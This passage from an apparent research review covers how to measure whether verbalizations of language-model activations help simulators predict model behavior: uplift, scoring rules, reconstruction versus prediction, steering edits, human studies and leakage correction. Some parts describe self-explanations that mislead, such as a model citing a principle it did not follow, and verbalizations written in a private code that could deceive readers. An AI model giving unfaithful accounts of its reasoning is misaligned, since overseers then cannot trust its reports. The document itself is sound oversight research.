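Editing the prompt makes it possible to test predictions about what causes a behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that finds odd behaviors in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code and gave the wrong range for a function. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The simulator is given the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior, and it estimates the probability that the claim is true. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit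 changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they leave out edits with effects in between. The false claims are about causes that the investigating model had chosen to test, so the simulator can't easily rule them out as implausible.

A verbalization can report everything relevant in the prompt and still fail on this target. Bazzani and Mossing make this point about the black-square test described earlier, which requires only a fact about the text. In their own version, the squares mark the right answer in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong one in the 31st. When Qwen3-8B gets that last question wrong, the judge must decide whether the model would have answered differently without the square. Scores on this version stopped improving early in training, and they suggest this is because activations may contain little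 information about what the model would have done otherwise. The CHIVE results are consistent with this, since none of the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested gave any uplift.

The last target concerns the model's internal processing. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, define it through activation patching. They run the target model on "Paris is the capital of" and on "Rome is the capital of", then copy an activation from the Rome run into the Paris run. The explainer predicts whether the output changes and what the new output will be. Of the five targets, this one comes closest to faithfulness, because the right answer depends on whether the model uses the information in the patched activation. But the result applies only to that layer, position and replacement. If the model also stores the information elsewhere, patching one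 vector may change nothing, even though the information matters.

The order of difficulty is only approximate. Anyone can predict the effect of deleting the whole question from the prompt, but predicting the fifth paragraph of a long reply may be impossible.

### Measuring uplift

A simulator can often predict a good deal without any verbalization. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the same simulator predict twice. Let x be the original input, y the model's answer, x′ the new input and e the explanation. The simulator P makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it:

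prediction without = P(x, y, x′)

prediction with = P(x, y, e, x′)

Over many cases, the uplift is

uplift = (share of correct predictions with e) − (share of correct predictions without e)

If a simulator is right in 60 of 100 cases without verbalizations and in 70 with them, the uplift is 10 percentage points. For forward prediction, we leave out y and x′ and ask the simulator to predict the answer to x.

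A simulator that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. To compare tests with different baselines, Mayne and colleagues divide the uplift by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized uplift = uplift / (1 − accuracy without e)

Normalized uplift is the gain in prediction accuracy divided by the largest gain possible from the baseline. Going from 60% to 70% gives 0.25, and going from 90% to 95% gives 0.5. One study tested models' explanations of their own answers, not activation verbalizations, and found raw gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible gain. Normalized uplift is unstable when the baseline is close to perfect. If the baseline is 98 correct out of 100, one extra correct prediction gives an uplift of 0.5.

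Uplift is an average, so it can hide explanations that mislead. In Mayne and colleagues' study, all five simulators made the wrong prediction for 5% to 15% of the self-explanations, depending on the model. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it avoids taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped. Someone using verbalizations to oversee a model would want to know how often they mislead, as well as the average gain.

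### When accuracy misleads

When a behavior is rare, a simulator can have high accuracy without ever predicting it. Suppose a target model refuses 5 of 100 requests. A simulator that always predicts compliance is right 95% of the time. If verbalizations let it catch 3 of the 5 refusals, with 2 false alarms, its accuracy rises to only 96%, even though it now finds most of the refusals. Testing on equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals shows the improvement more clearly.

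A similar problem arises when the target model is usually right, because a simulator can then do well just by solving the task itself. Hase and Bansal therefore balance cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. They also require a prediction for every input. Otherwise, a method that explained only a few easy cases could look better than one that explained every case.

Accuracy also ignores how confident a prediction is. This matters because language models usually sample their replies, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and an answer the next. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 70% of the time, and three simulators give the probability of refusal as 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99. If we count any probability above 0.5 as a prediction of refusal, all three are right 70% of the time.

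A proper scoring rule can tell them apart. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines a rule as proper if a perfect probabilistic forecast gets the best expected score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to what actually happened. For both, lower is better:

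| Stated probability of refusal | Accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 70% | 0.246 | 0.685 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.99 | 70% | 0.294 | 1.389 |

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the Brier score never exceeds 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Fluent confabulations could therefore cause a few confident errors that dominate the log loss of a whole test. An overseer may want this if a single confident error would be very harmful, but the Brier score is a steadier basis for comparing verbalizers. Lower scores are better under both rules, so uplift is the score without the verbalization minus the score with it.

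A simulator is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Calibration matters when someone acts on the probability itself, for example to decide which conversations a human should review. But a simulator that gives the overall refusal rate for every request is perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't separate requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and this separation, so a better score alone doesn't show which of them a verbalization improved.

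Accuracy is good enough when the behavior is close to deterministic, the cases are balanced and the simulator only has to choose an option, as people in an experiment often do. Karvonen and colleagues report both accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Neither measures calibration, so a simulator that gave 0.51 to every true claim and 0.49 to every false one would get a perfect score on both.

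### How far reconstruction and prediction can separate

A verbalization can be nearly perfect by one criterion and worthless by the other. For example, suppose a model's activation has two independent parts, a and b, both normally distributed around zero, where a has variance 99 and b has variance 1. The model refuses a request whenever b is positive.

Suppose that a verbalization gives the exact value of a and nothing else. The reconstructor's best guess for b is its mean, 0, so the only error is the variance of b:

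FVE = 1 − 1/100 = 0.99

Since *a* is independent of *b*, a simulator given this text can only guess whether the model will refuse, and is right half the time.

Another verbalization gives only the sign of b. The reconstructor guesses 0 for a. When b is positive, its average is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the reconstructor guesses 0.80 for b, or −0.80 when b is negative. This removes 2/π ≈ 0.64 of the variance of b:

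FVE = 0.64/100 ≈ 0.006

This text is almost useless for rebuilding the activation, but it predicts every refusal. Two combinations complete the picture:

| Content of the verbalization | FVE | Accuracy in predicting refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value of a | 0.990 | 50% |
| Sign of b | 0.006 | 100% |
| Exact value of a, correct sign of b | 0.996 | 100% |
| Exact value of a, wrong sign of b | 0.971 | 0% |

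The last row assumes that the reconstructor and the simulator both use the text as if it were correct. The reconstruction criterion scores the correct sign only 0.025 higher than the wrong one, and a verbalization that is wrong about every refusal still has an FVE of 0.971. Real NLAs have much lower FVEs, so a drop of this size would be easy to miss.

The result in this example depends on the behavior we chose. If the model refused when a was positive, the text with the exact value of a would predict every refusal, and the sign of b would be useless. Important behaviors don't necessarily depend on low-variance parts of an activation, but they can. The FVE doesn't account for this because it weights each direction by how much it varies, regardless of its effect on behavior.

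### Putting the rebuilt activation back into the model

One remedy is to weight the directions by their effect on the output. The researcher replaces the original activation with the rebuilt one, runs the remaining layers, and compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

p(t) is the original probability of token t, q(t) is its probability after the replacement, and the sum runs over all tokens. The KL divergence is 0 if the output is unchanged. In the toy model, rebuilding from the exact value of a sets b to 0, so the model never refuses. Rebuilding from the sign of b preserves every refusal but loses anything else that depends on a.

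Some evidence suggests that this matters in real models. Dingeto found that specific facts barely affected the Qwen NLA's reconstruction score but did show up in the model's own next-token predictions.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a demanding version of the output test with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features, called latents, from a large learned set. A language model then writes a description of each latent. If the descriptions were good enough, another language model could use them and the input text to predict which latents should be active and how strongly, and so replace part of a layer's computation. EleutherAI tested this on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, around 50 of which were active at a time.

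In preliminary experiments, replacing the autoencoder's encoder with the descriptions almost completely destroyed the target model's performance. Llama 3.1 8B, using the descriptions, identified only about 40% of the active latents. It correctly identified about 90% of the inactive ones, but there were so many that the rest produced about 13,000 false positives. EleutherAI estimates that it would have to identify at least 99.9% of the inactive latents correctly for the target model to write coherent text. The predicted activation strengths had correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values.

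An easier version left out the inactive latents and used the true strengths. Even then, missing some of the strongest latents could push the KL divergence above 10 nats, making the original model's likely tokens more than 20,000 times less probable, as a geometric average. But keeping only the strongest 20% of the active latents gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping them all. An incomplete description can therefore preserve much of the output if it covers the right things. These were general descriptions of latents, not verbalizations of single activations, so we can't infer from the failure how an NLA would do.

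The output test still measures how useful a text is to a reconstructor, not to a reader. In an NLA, the reconstructor has learned from the verbalizer's writing, so text in a private code, like the one in Dingeto's toy setting, could preserve the model's output perfectly and still mislead anyone who read it. EleutherAI's set-up was less exposed to this problem because Llama had not been trained together with the model that wrote the descriptions. But Llama had to estimate thousands of numbers, and a person could still predict what the model is about to do from a description that was inadequate for that task.

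### Steering with an edited verbalization

Passive prediction has a different weakness. A simulator can predict correctly from information that the target model has but doesn't use. Steering with an edited verbalization tests for this. In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the difference Δ between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and the original text, and added it to the activation h:

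h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. Only the difference between the two rebuilt vectors is added, so errors they share cancel out.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the couplet's endings. But only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the vector rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used a layer that earlier work had linked to planning rhymes. The failure on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer rather than a false verbalization.

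The reward experiment avoids the objection that editing a verbalization simply makes a word more likely. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five verbalizations of the last token of the tag that closed the reward formula, averaged the resulting vectors, and added the average at that token. They repeated this ten times with new verbalizations. The edits raised the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

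But whether Opus 4.6 gives an even number depends on the size of the reward, small details of the prompt and even numerical details of the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the set-up appears impossible to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The experiment is evidence that editing a verbalization can change behavior in the intended direction, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this works.

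Vitenko provides an independent test with more cases. The last paragraph of each verbalization usually predicts the coming text. Vitenko replaced it with a fixed passage that predicted either a doubt ("Wait, let me double-check that.") or a continuation of the solution, and added the resulting vector once, at α = 0.25. The test covered 200 paragraph breaks before an ordinary paragraph and 200 before one that began with "Wait". These are the shares of continuations in which the next paragraph opened with a doubt:

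| Position of the break | No vector | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before "Wait" | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit had the intended effect, and the random vector had little. But the doubt edit contains the word "Wait", so the objection to "mouse" applies to it too. At higher strengths, even the control edits suppressed doubt. Vitenko also didn't test whether the rest of the verbalization was necessary. The same two passages might have produced similar vectors without any description of the activation. If so, the result would show that the reconstructor can turn English into useful steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer had described the activation correctly.

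Steering provides evidence about causes that passive prediction can't, but it doesn't replace passive prediction, because the information that best predicts a behavior isn't always the best means of controlling it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) tested sparse autoencoders, probes and two methods that translate activations into likely words. It measured how often strengthening a concept, such as coffee or chess, brought it into the output, and whether the output stayed coherent. Success varied between concepts and models, and steering often made the output less coherent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against a verbalization. Steering and prediction tests also have to stay separate. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their simulators change the prompt or the activations,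 because a simulator that could might run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

Even a successful edit may only push the model toward a certain output. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to check. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to work through a series of operations and write down each result. They then changed the internal representation of one written result without changing the visible text. The models applied the next operation to the changed value, and when the researchers chose a different next operation, the answer changed accordingly. A vector that merely promoted one answer would not have made the answer depend on the operation in this way.

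A similar check for the reward experiment could use a system prompt that rewards odd numbers instead of even ones. If the added vector changes "reward" to "penalty" in the model's processing, it should now make odd answers less common. If it only promotes odd numbers, it should make them more common, as before.

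## Running the test with human and model simulators

Uplift depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. An explanation that helps a weak simulator may add nothing for a strong one, and one that helps a language model may be useless to a person. Most current tests derive from an experiment that Hase and Bansal ran with 32 undergraduates in 2020. Researchers have since replaced most of the human simulators with language models, which makes large tests affordable but leaves little direct evidence about whether explanations help people.

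### The protocol with human simulators

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had proposed both forward and counterfactual simulation in 2017. Some early forward tests explained the same inputs that participants then had to predict, so the explanation could give the answer away. Hase and Bansal kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. Their forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 inputs, each with its correct label and the model's prediction but no explanation.
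2. Without looking back at these examples, the participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant returns to the same 16 examples, which now come with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again, still without any explanation of them.

The uplift is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2.

In the counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the input, then predicts the model's output for the edited version. There is no separate learning phase. After 16 or 32 cases, the participant goes through the same cases again with an explanation of each original prediction. The edit leaves the model's output unchanged in half of the cases, so a participant who always answers "no change" scores 50%.

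In one case, the model had rated the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that counted most toward that rating. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." Both words are still in it, which suggests that the rating would stay positive, and it did.

The target models were small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation:

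- LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behavior near the input and lists the five features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction rarely changes.
- Prototype shows the most similar example that the model has learned.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

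The table groups the 2,166 collected responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test, and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
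| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME helped with census records, and Prototype helped in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation had any effect, so either result could be due to chance. The 95% intervals extend roughly 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so the other results don't rule out a benefit from the remaining methods.

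Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Composite and LIME got the highest ratings, but the ratings didn't predict whether a participant's next answer would be correct. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

No group went through the second round without explanations, so some of the uplift could come from studying the same examples twice. Some participants also found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time they had to predict, so the forward test partly measured memory. The automatic edits often produced sentences that no reviewer would write, as the edited review shows.

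Later researchers kept the comparison between predictions with and without explanations but changed most other parts of the test. Language models now make most of the predictions, with the examples in view throughout, which removes the memory problem. The explanations are usually sentences instead of weights or rules. Researchers have also replaced the edited inputs with either real records or model-written questions.

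### Precision and generality

An explanation in sentences can apply to many inputs besides the one it was written for. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured how well GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations of their own answers predict their answers to other questions. A language model first writes follow-up questions that the explanation seems to apply to. An annotator then decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one. Finally, the model that gave the explanation answers the questions.

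Let C be the set of follow-up questions for which the explanation implies an answer. The two measures are

precision = (questions in C where the model gives the implied answer) / (all questions in C)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions in C)

For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. In the table below, the question about pork belly and GPT-4's answer to it are real, and the other rows are invented to complete the calculation:

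| Follow-up question | Implied answer | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? | Yes | No |
| Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes |
| Do most restaurants in Morocco serve bacon? | No | No |
| Is it hard to find a taxi in Casablanca? | None | Not needed |

The explanation implies an answer to three questions, and GPT-4 gives that answer to two of them, so the precision is 2/3.

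One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "is" and "in". The first two questions share "hard", "find" and "Casablanca" out of six different words, so their similarity is 0.5. Neither shares a word with the third, so the average over the three pairs is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, which gives a generality of 0.83.

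Deciding what an explanation implies is partly subjective. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a model's explanation that monkeys don't outlive people because monkeys have a shorter average lifespan implies an answer about whether turtles outlive sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore told annotators to treat the task as one of logical implication and to use their own general knowledge only where the explanation left something out.

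On StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. The test can also detect bad explanations. When the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012). Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with each other, so random disagreement about plausibility is unlikely to explain the result. Together with the ratings in Hase and Bansal's experiment, this is good evidence that asking readers whether a verbalization seems right can't replace a prediction test.

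Precision has two weaknesses as a measure of usefulness. It has no baseline, so we can't tell how many of the answers a person could have predicted without the explanation. It also leaves out every question for which the explanation implies no answer (about 40% of the follow-ups on StrategyQA), so an explanation that covers only easy questions can have high precision. Measuring uplift and requiring a prediction for every question avoids both problems.

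Chen and colleagues also checked whether a language model could take the annotators' place. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two annotators agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree:

| Task | Two people | A person and GPT-3.5 | A person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
| Choosing the response that people prefer | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But people agreed with each other only moderately on the first task and less on the second, so this standard is easy to meet.

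### Automated simulation

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which GPT-4 makes all the predictions. It covers twelve topics related to safety, including sycophancy, power seeking and hiring decisions. Each topic has 15 scenario templates with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. Every scenario ends in a yes/no question with no objectively correct answer, so GPT-4 can't predict the target model's answer just by working out the right one. The test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions, which makes it harder to succeed by copying the answer to a similar case.

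For each test question, GPT-4 receives the ten most similar training questions, with the target model's probability of answering "yes" to each and an explanation of each answer. It then estimates the target model's probability of answering "yes" to the test question, for which it gets no explanation. The score is the KL divergence between the estimated and true probabilities, so lower is better.

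Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation. One shows a similar question that the target model answered differently, one is the target model's own reasoning, and the other two list the words that most influenced the answer. For a target model with 3 billion parameters, the average score (lower is better) was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For Vicuna 7B, a larger model, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them. No method reliably beat the control across topics. Differences were larger on single topics, in both directions. Showing contrasting questions improved the score for the smaller model on sycophancy from 0.19 to 0.15, but showing Vicuna's own reasoning worsened the score for Vicuna on situational awareness from 0.12 to 0.27.

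To check whether GPT-4 had failed because it couldn't use the explanations, the researchers replaced the target model with a simple formula of five variables and wrote accurate explanations of it. A vague description improved GPT-4's score from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights improved it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation of a simple rule, so the failure more likely came from the explanations themselves. Ten people who each spent 40 hours on questions from five of the topics also showed no clear overall gain. However, the explanations came from small models from 2023, and Mayne and colleagues later measured gains from self-explanations for all 18 newer models they tested.

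*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that, like verbalizations, come from activations. The target models were text classifiers, some of which predicted a person's profession from a short biography. A mathematical method split their activations into concepts, each described by a short list of words or a label. The simulator first received a description of the task and the concepts that mattered most for each class. In most versions, it then received example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each prediction. Finally, it predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations for those texts.

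When the classes had their real names, the explanations made no measurable difference. The simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could read a biography and recognize a surgeon without knowing anything about the classifier. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

*ConSim* also compares prediction with reconstruction. Methods whose concepts preserved more of the activation tended to rank higher in simulatability, but the rank correlation was only 0.39. It was 0.46 for a measure of how well the reconstruction preserved the model's output probabilities. Singular value decomposition ranked last with GPT-4o-mini, below giving the simulator no explanation, although it has the smallest squared reconstruction error possible for a linear method with a given number of concepts. Non-negative matrix factorization, which builds activations only by adding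 parts, ranked first. Its squared error can't be lower than that of singular value decomposition with the same number of concepts, but its parts may be easier to describe in words.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares explanations of different origins on the same 1,204 pairs of questions. In each pair, both questions are about the same passage. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, sees the target model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to the other. Some of the explanations are verbalized attributions. To produce these, the researchers change parts of the passage, measure how much each change affects the answer, and put the most influential part into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The others are rationales that the target model writes itself, either as step-by-step reasoning before it answers or as a justification afterwards.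 The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent English | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
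| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Fluency did not help here either. The rewritten attributions read better than the fixed sentences but produced much smaller gains than the influential sentence alone. The step-by-step reasoning also did best with a second simulator, though its gain for Llama was 17.9 points instead of 24.0.

Much of that gain was not specific to Llama. When the simulator used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, about three quarters as much. The reasoning apparently contained a lot of information about the passage that would help predict the answers of any model that had read it.

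The study also trained a small student model to imitate each target model, with and without explanations in the training data. Only the step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the student. For attributions, the student's gains correlated weakly or negatively with GPT-5-mini's. An explanation can therefore help a simulator that reads it but be of little use as training data.

### Choosing the simulator and the questions

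A weak simulator tends to make explanations look more useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same explanations to two model simulators. The weaker one gained 30 to 32 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, mainly because the stronger one was already right more often without help. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker simulator's baseline was only 40.5%, below chance, probably because the simulators could decline to answer. If so, part of the gain may come from attempting more questions, which is another reason to require a prediction every time. For oversight, the most relevant result is the uplift for a simulator as capable as the overseer. Mayne and colleagues averaged over five simulators so that their results would not depend on any one of them.

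A simulator that resembles the target model can predict its answer by answering the same question. If the two models had similar training, this may work well without any explanation, which raises the baseline and hides how much the explanation would help anyone else. A similar model might also pick up on odd wording that means nothing to a person. When Mayne and colleagues compared a model's own explanations with those that other models wrote for it, they used only simulators from outside both model families. For a similar reason, a test of an NLA should not use its reconstructor as the simulator.

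Which explanations can do well also depends on what the simulator sees. *ALMANACS* and *ConSim* never explain the tested input, so an explanation can help only by revealing something that also applies to other inputs. This suits general descriptions of a model but puts verbalizations at a disadvantage, because each describes one activation. Suppose a simulator studies ten travel questions with verbalizations, then has to predict the model's answer to "Train or taxi to the airport?" without one. A verbalization of that question's activation might mention that the flight leaves before the first train, but the simulator would not see it. Showing it would test the verbalizer more fairly, but the text might state the answer, a problem that leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct for. Some newer tests give the simulator tools to examine activations itself.

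The choice of questions can affect accuracy more than the explanations do. Hong and Roth gave people seven kinds of follow-up questions about GPT-4's answers. Without explanations, accuracy was 82% when a follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it reversed an assumption in the original question. Explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found similar variation between topics, with self-explanations providing 6% of the possible gain on moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes records. A single overall score for a verbalizer would therefore depend heavily on the mix of questions.

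Model simulators are far cheaper than people. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. The ten people who checked *ALMANACS* worked 400 hours in total, which would cost $6,000 at the $15 an hour that Hase and Bansal paid. Automated tests can therefore compare many more verbalizers and settings than human studies can.

### How far the evidence about people goes

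Model simulators are cheap, but they are only useful if their results also hold for people, and the evidence for this is mixed. Besides the agreement that Chen and colleagues measured, GPT-4 and people reached the same overall result in *ALMANACS*. However, the target models' reasoning and the lists of influential words helped people but not GPT-4 predict hiring decisions, and GPT-4 predicted more accurately than people on almost every task. Poché and colleagues got similar rankings of explanation methods from GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models, but acknowledge that there is no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

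Hong and Roth found a larger difference. On the questions that people answered, the model simulator agreed with the person's yes/no prediction only about 60% of the time. Explanations raised the 28 participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a much smaller gain than either model simulator made. The models' averages cover more questions and more target models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large is a reason not to use model uplift as an estimate of human uplift.

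The participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, much more than their accuracy did. Their written comments suggest how an explanation can mislead. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer. Verbalizations are often fluent and specific, so they could easily mislead people in the same way.

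Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which people use activation verbalizations to predict a model's behavior. Existing studies with people instead use feature weights, rules, similar examples and explanations that models write about their own answers. Two studies come closer to such an experiment.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predict its traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. The researchers compared these predictions with scores computed from the model's activations, not with the chatbot's actual replies. By that measure, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. Some participants saw a chart of the scores, but only after making their predictions. The chart increased their trust in the chatbot, but the experiment can't show whether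 that trust was justified.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) examines how two description formats affect people's understanding of features in GPT-2. Its descriptions, like those in EleutherAI's experiment, are more general than verbalizations of single activations. The study included only features with accurate descriptions in both formats, so its results can't show how people would handle verbalizations that mix true and false claims.

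### How many predictions a test needs

Suppose a simulator is right 70% of the time without verbalizations, and we want to detect a rise to 75%. The usual standard is 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. This means that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five, and would report a difference only one time in twenty if there were none. With separate groups of predictions, the number needed in each group is

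n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Here this gives

n ≈ 7.85 · (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The whole test therefore needs about 2,500 predictions. Hase and Bansal had only 179 to 320 responses for each entry in their results, so they could not rule out gains of five points. Hong and Roth's human study had 700 questions in each phase and found a rise from 61.4% to 63.4%. Detecting a rise that small would take about 9,200 predictions per group.

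A paired design, in which the simulator predicts every case both with and without the verbalization, can need far fewer. Only the cases where the result changes provide information about the uplift. Let b be the share of cases that go from wrong to right and c the share that go from right to wrong. The number of cases needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 · (b + c) / (b − c)²

All three rows of this table have an uplift of five points:

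| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 470 |
| 20% | 15% | about 1,100 |
| 22.5% | 17.5% | about 1,250 |

In the last row, the two predictions are as unrelated as if different simulators had made them, so pairing doesn't help. Pairing helps most when the verbalization leaves most predictions unchanged. Pairing is easier with a model, which can make the two predictions in separate conversations, while a person may remember the first prediction when making the second.

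These figures assume that the cases are independent. Predictions are usually more alike when they come from the same person or concern questions from the same template, and running a model several times on the same question doesn't add independent cases. A common correction multiplies the required number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per person and r is the correlation between them. With 32 cases per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.55, so the 470 cases in the first row become about 1,200. That would take 38 participants, slightly more than the number of students in the 2020 experiment, so a human test of verbalizations would be practical if the uplift were at least five points and most predictions stayed the same.

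## Correcting for explanations that state the answer

An explanation can produce a large uplift in the simulator's accuracy just by stating the output to be predicted. This problem is called label leakage. For example, if the verbalization for the airport question is "The model is about to recommend a taxi," a simulator that relies on this text will predict the reply correctly. But the text doesn't explain why the model recommends a taxi, so it gives the simulator little help in predicting what the model would recommend for a noon flight.

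Leakage is a fault when researchers treat the resulting uplift as evidence that the text gives the model's reasons. Someone who wants a warning before a model acts may still be satisfied with a correct statement of what it will do.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction that later work still uses as a reference point. The simulator predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the input and the explanation, and from the explanation alone. If the third prediction is right, the item counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the uplift separately for leaking and non-leaking items and average the two results, however many items each group has:

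LAS = ½ · (uplift on leaking items + uplift on non-leaking items)

An invented test with 100 items shows the effect:

| Group | Items | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 54 (60%) | 81 (90%) | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) | −10 points |
| All | 100 | 59 (59%) | 85 (85%) | +26 points |

The raw uplift is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (30 − 10)/2 = 10. The raw figure doesn't show that the explanations did slight harm when they didn't reveal the answer.

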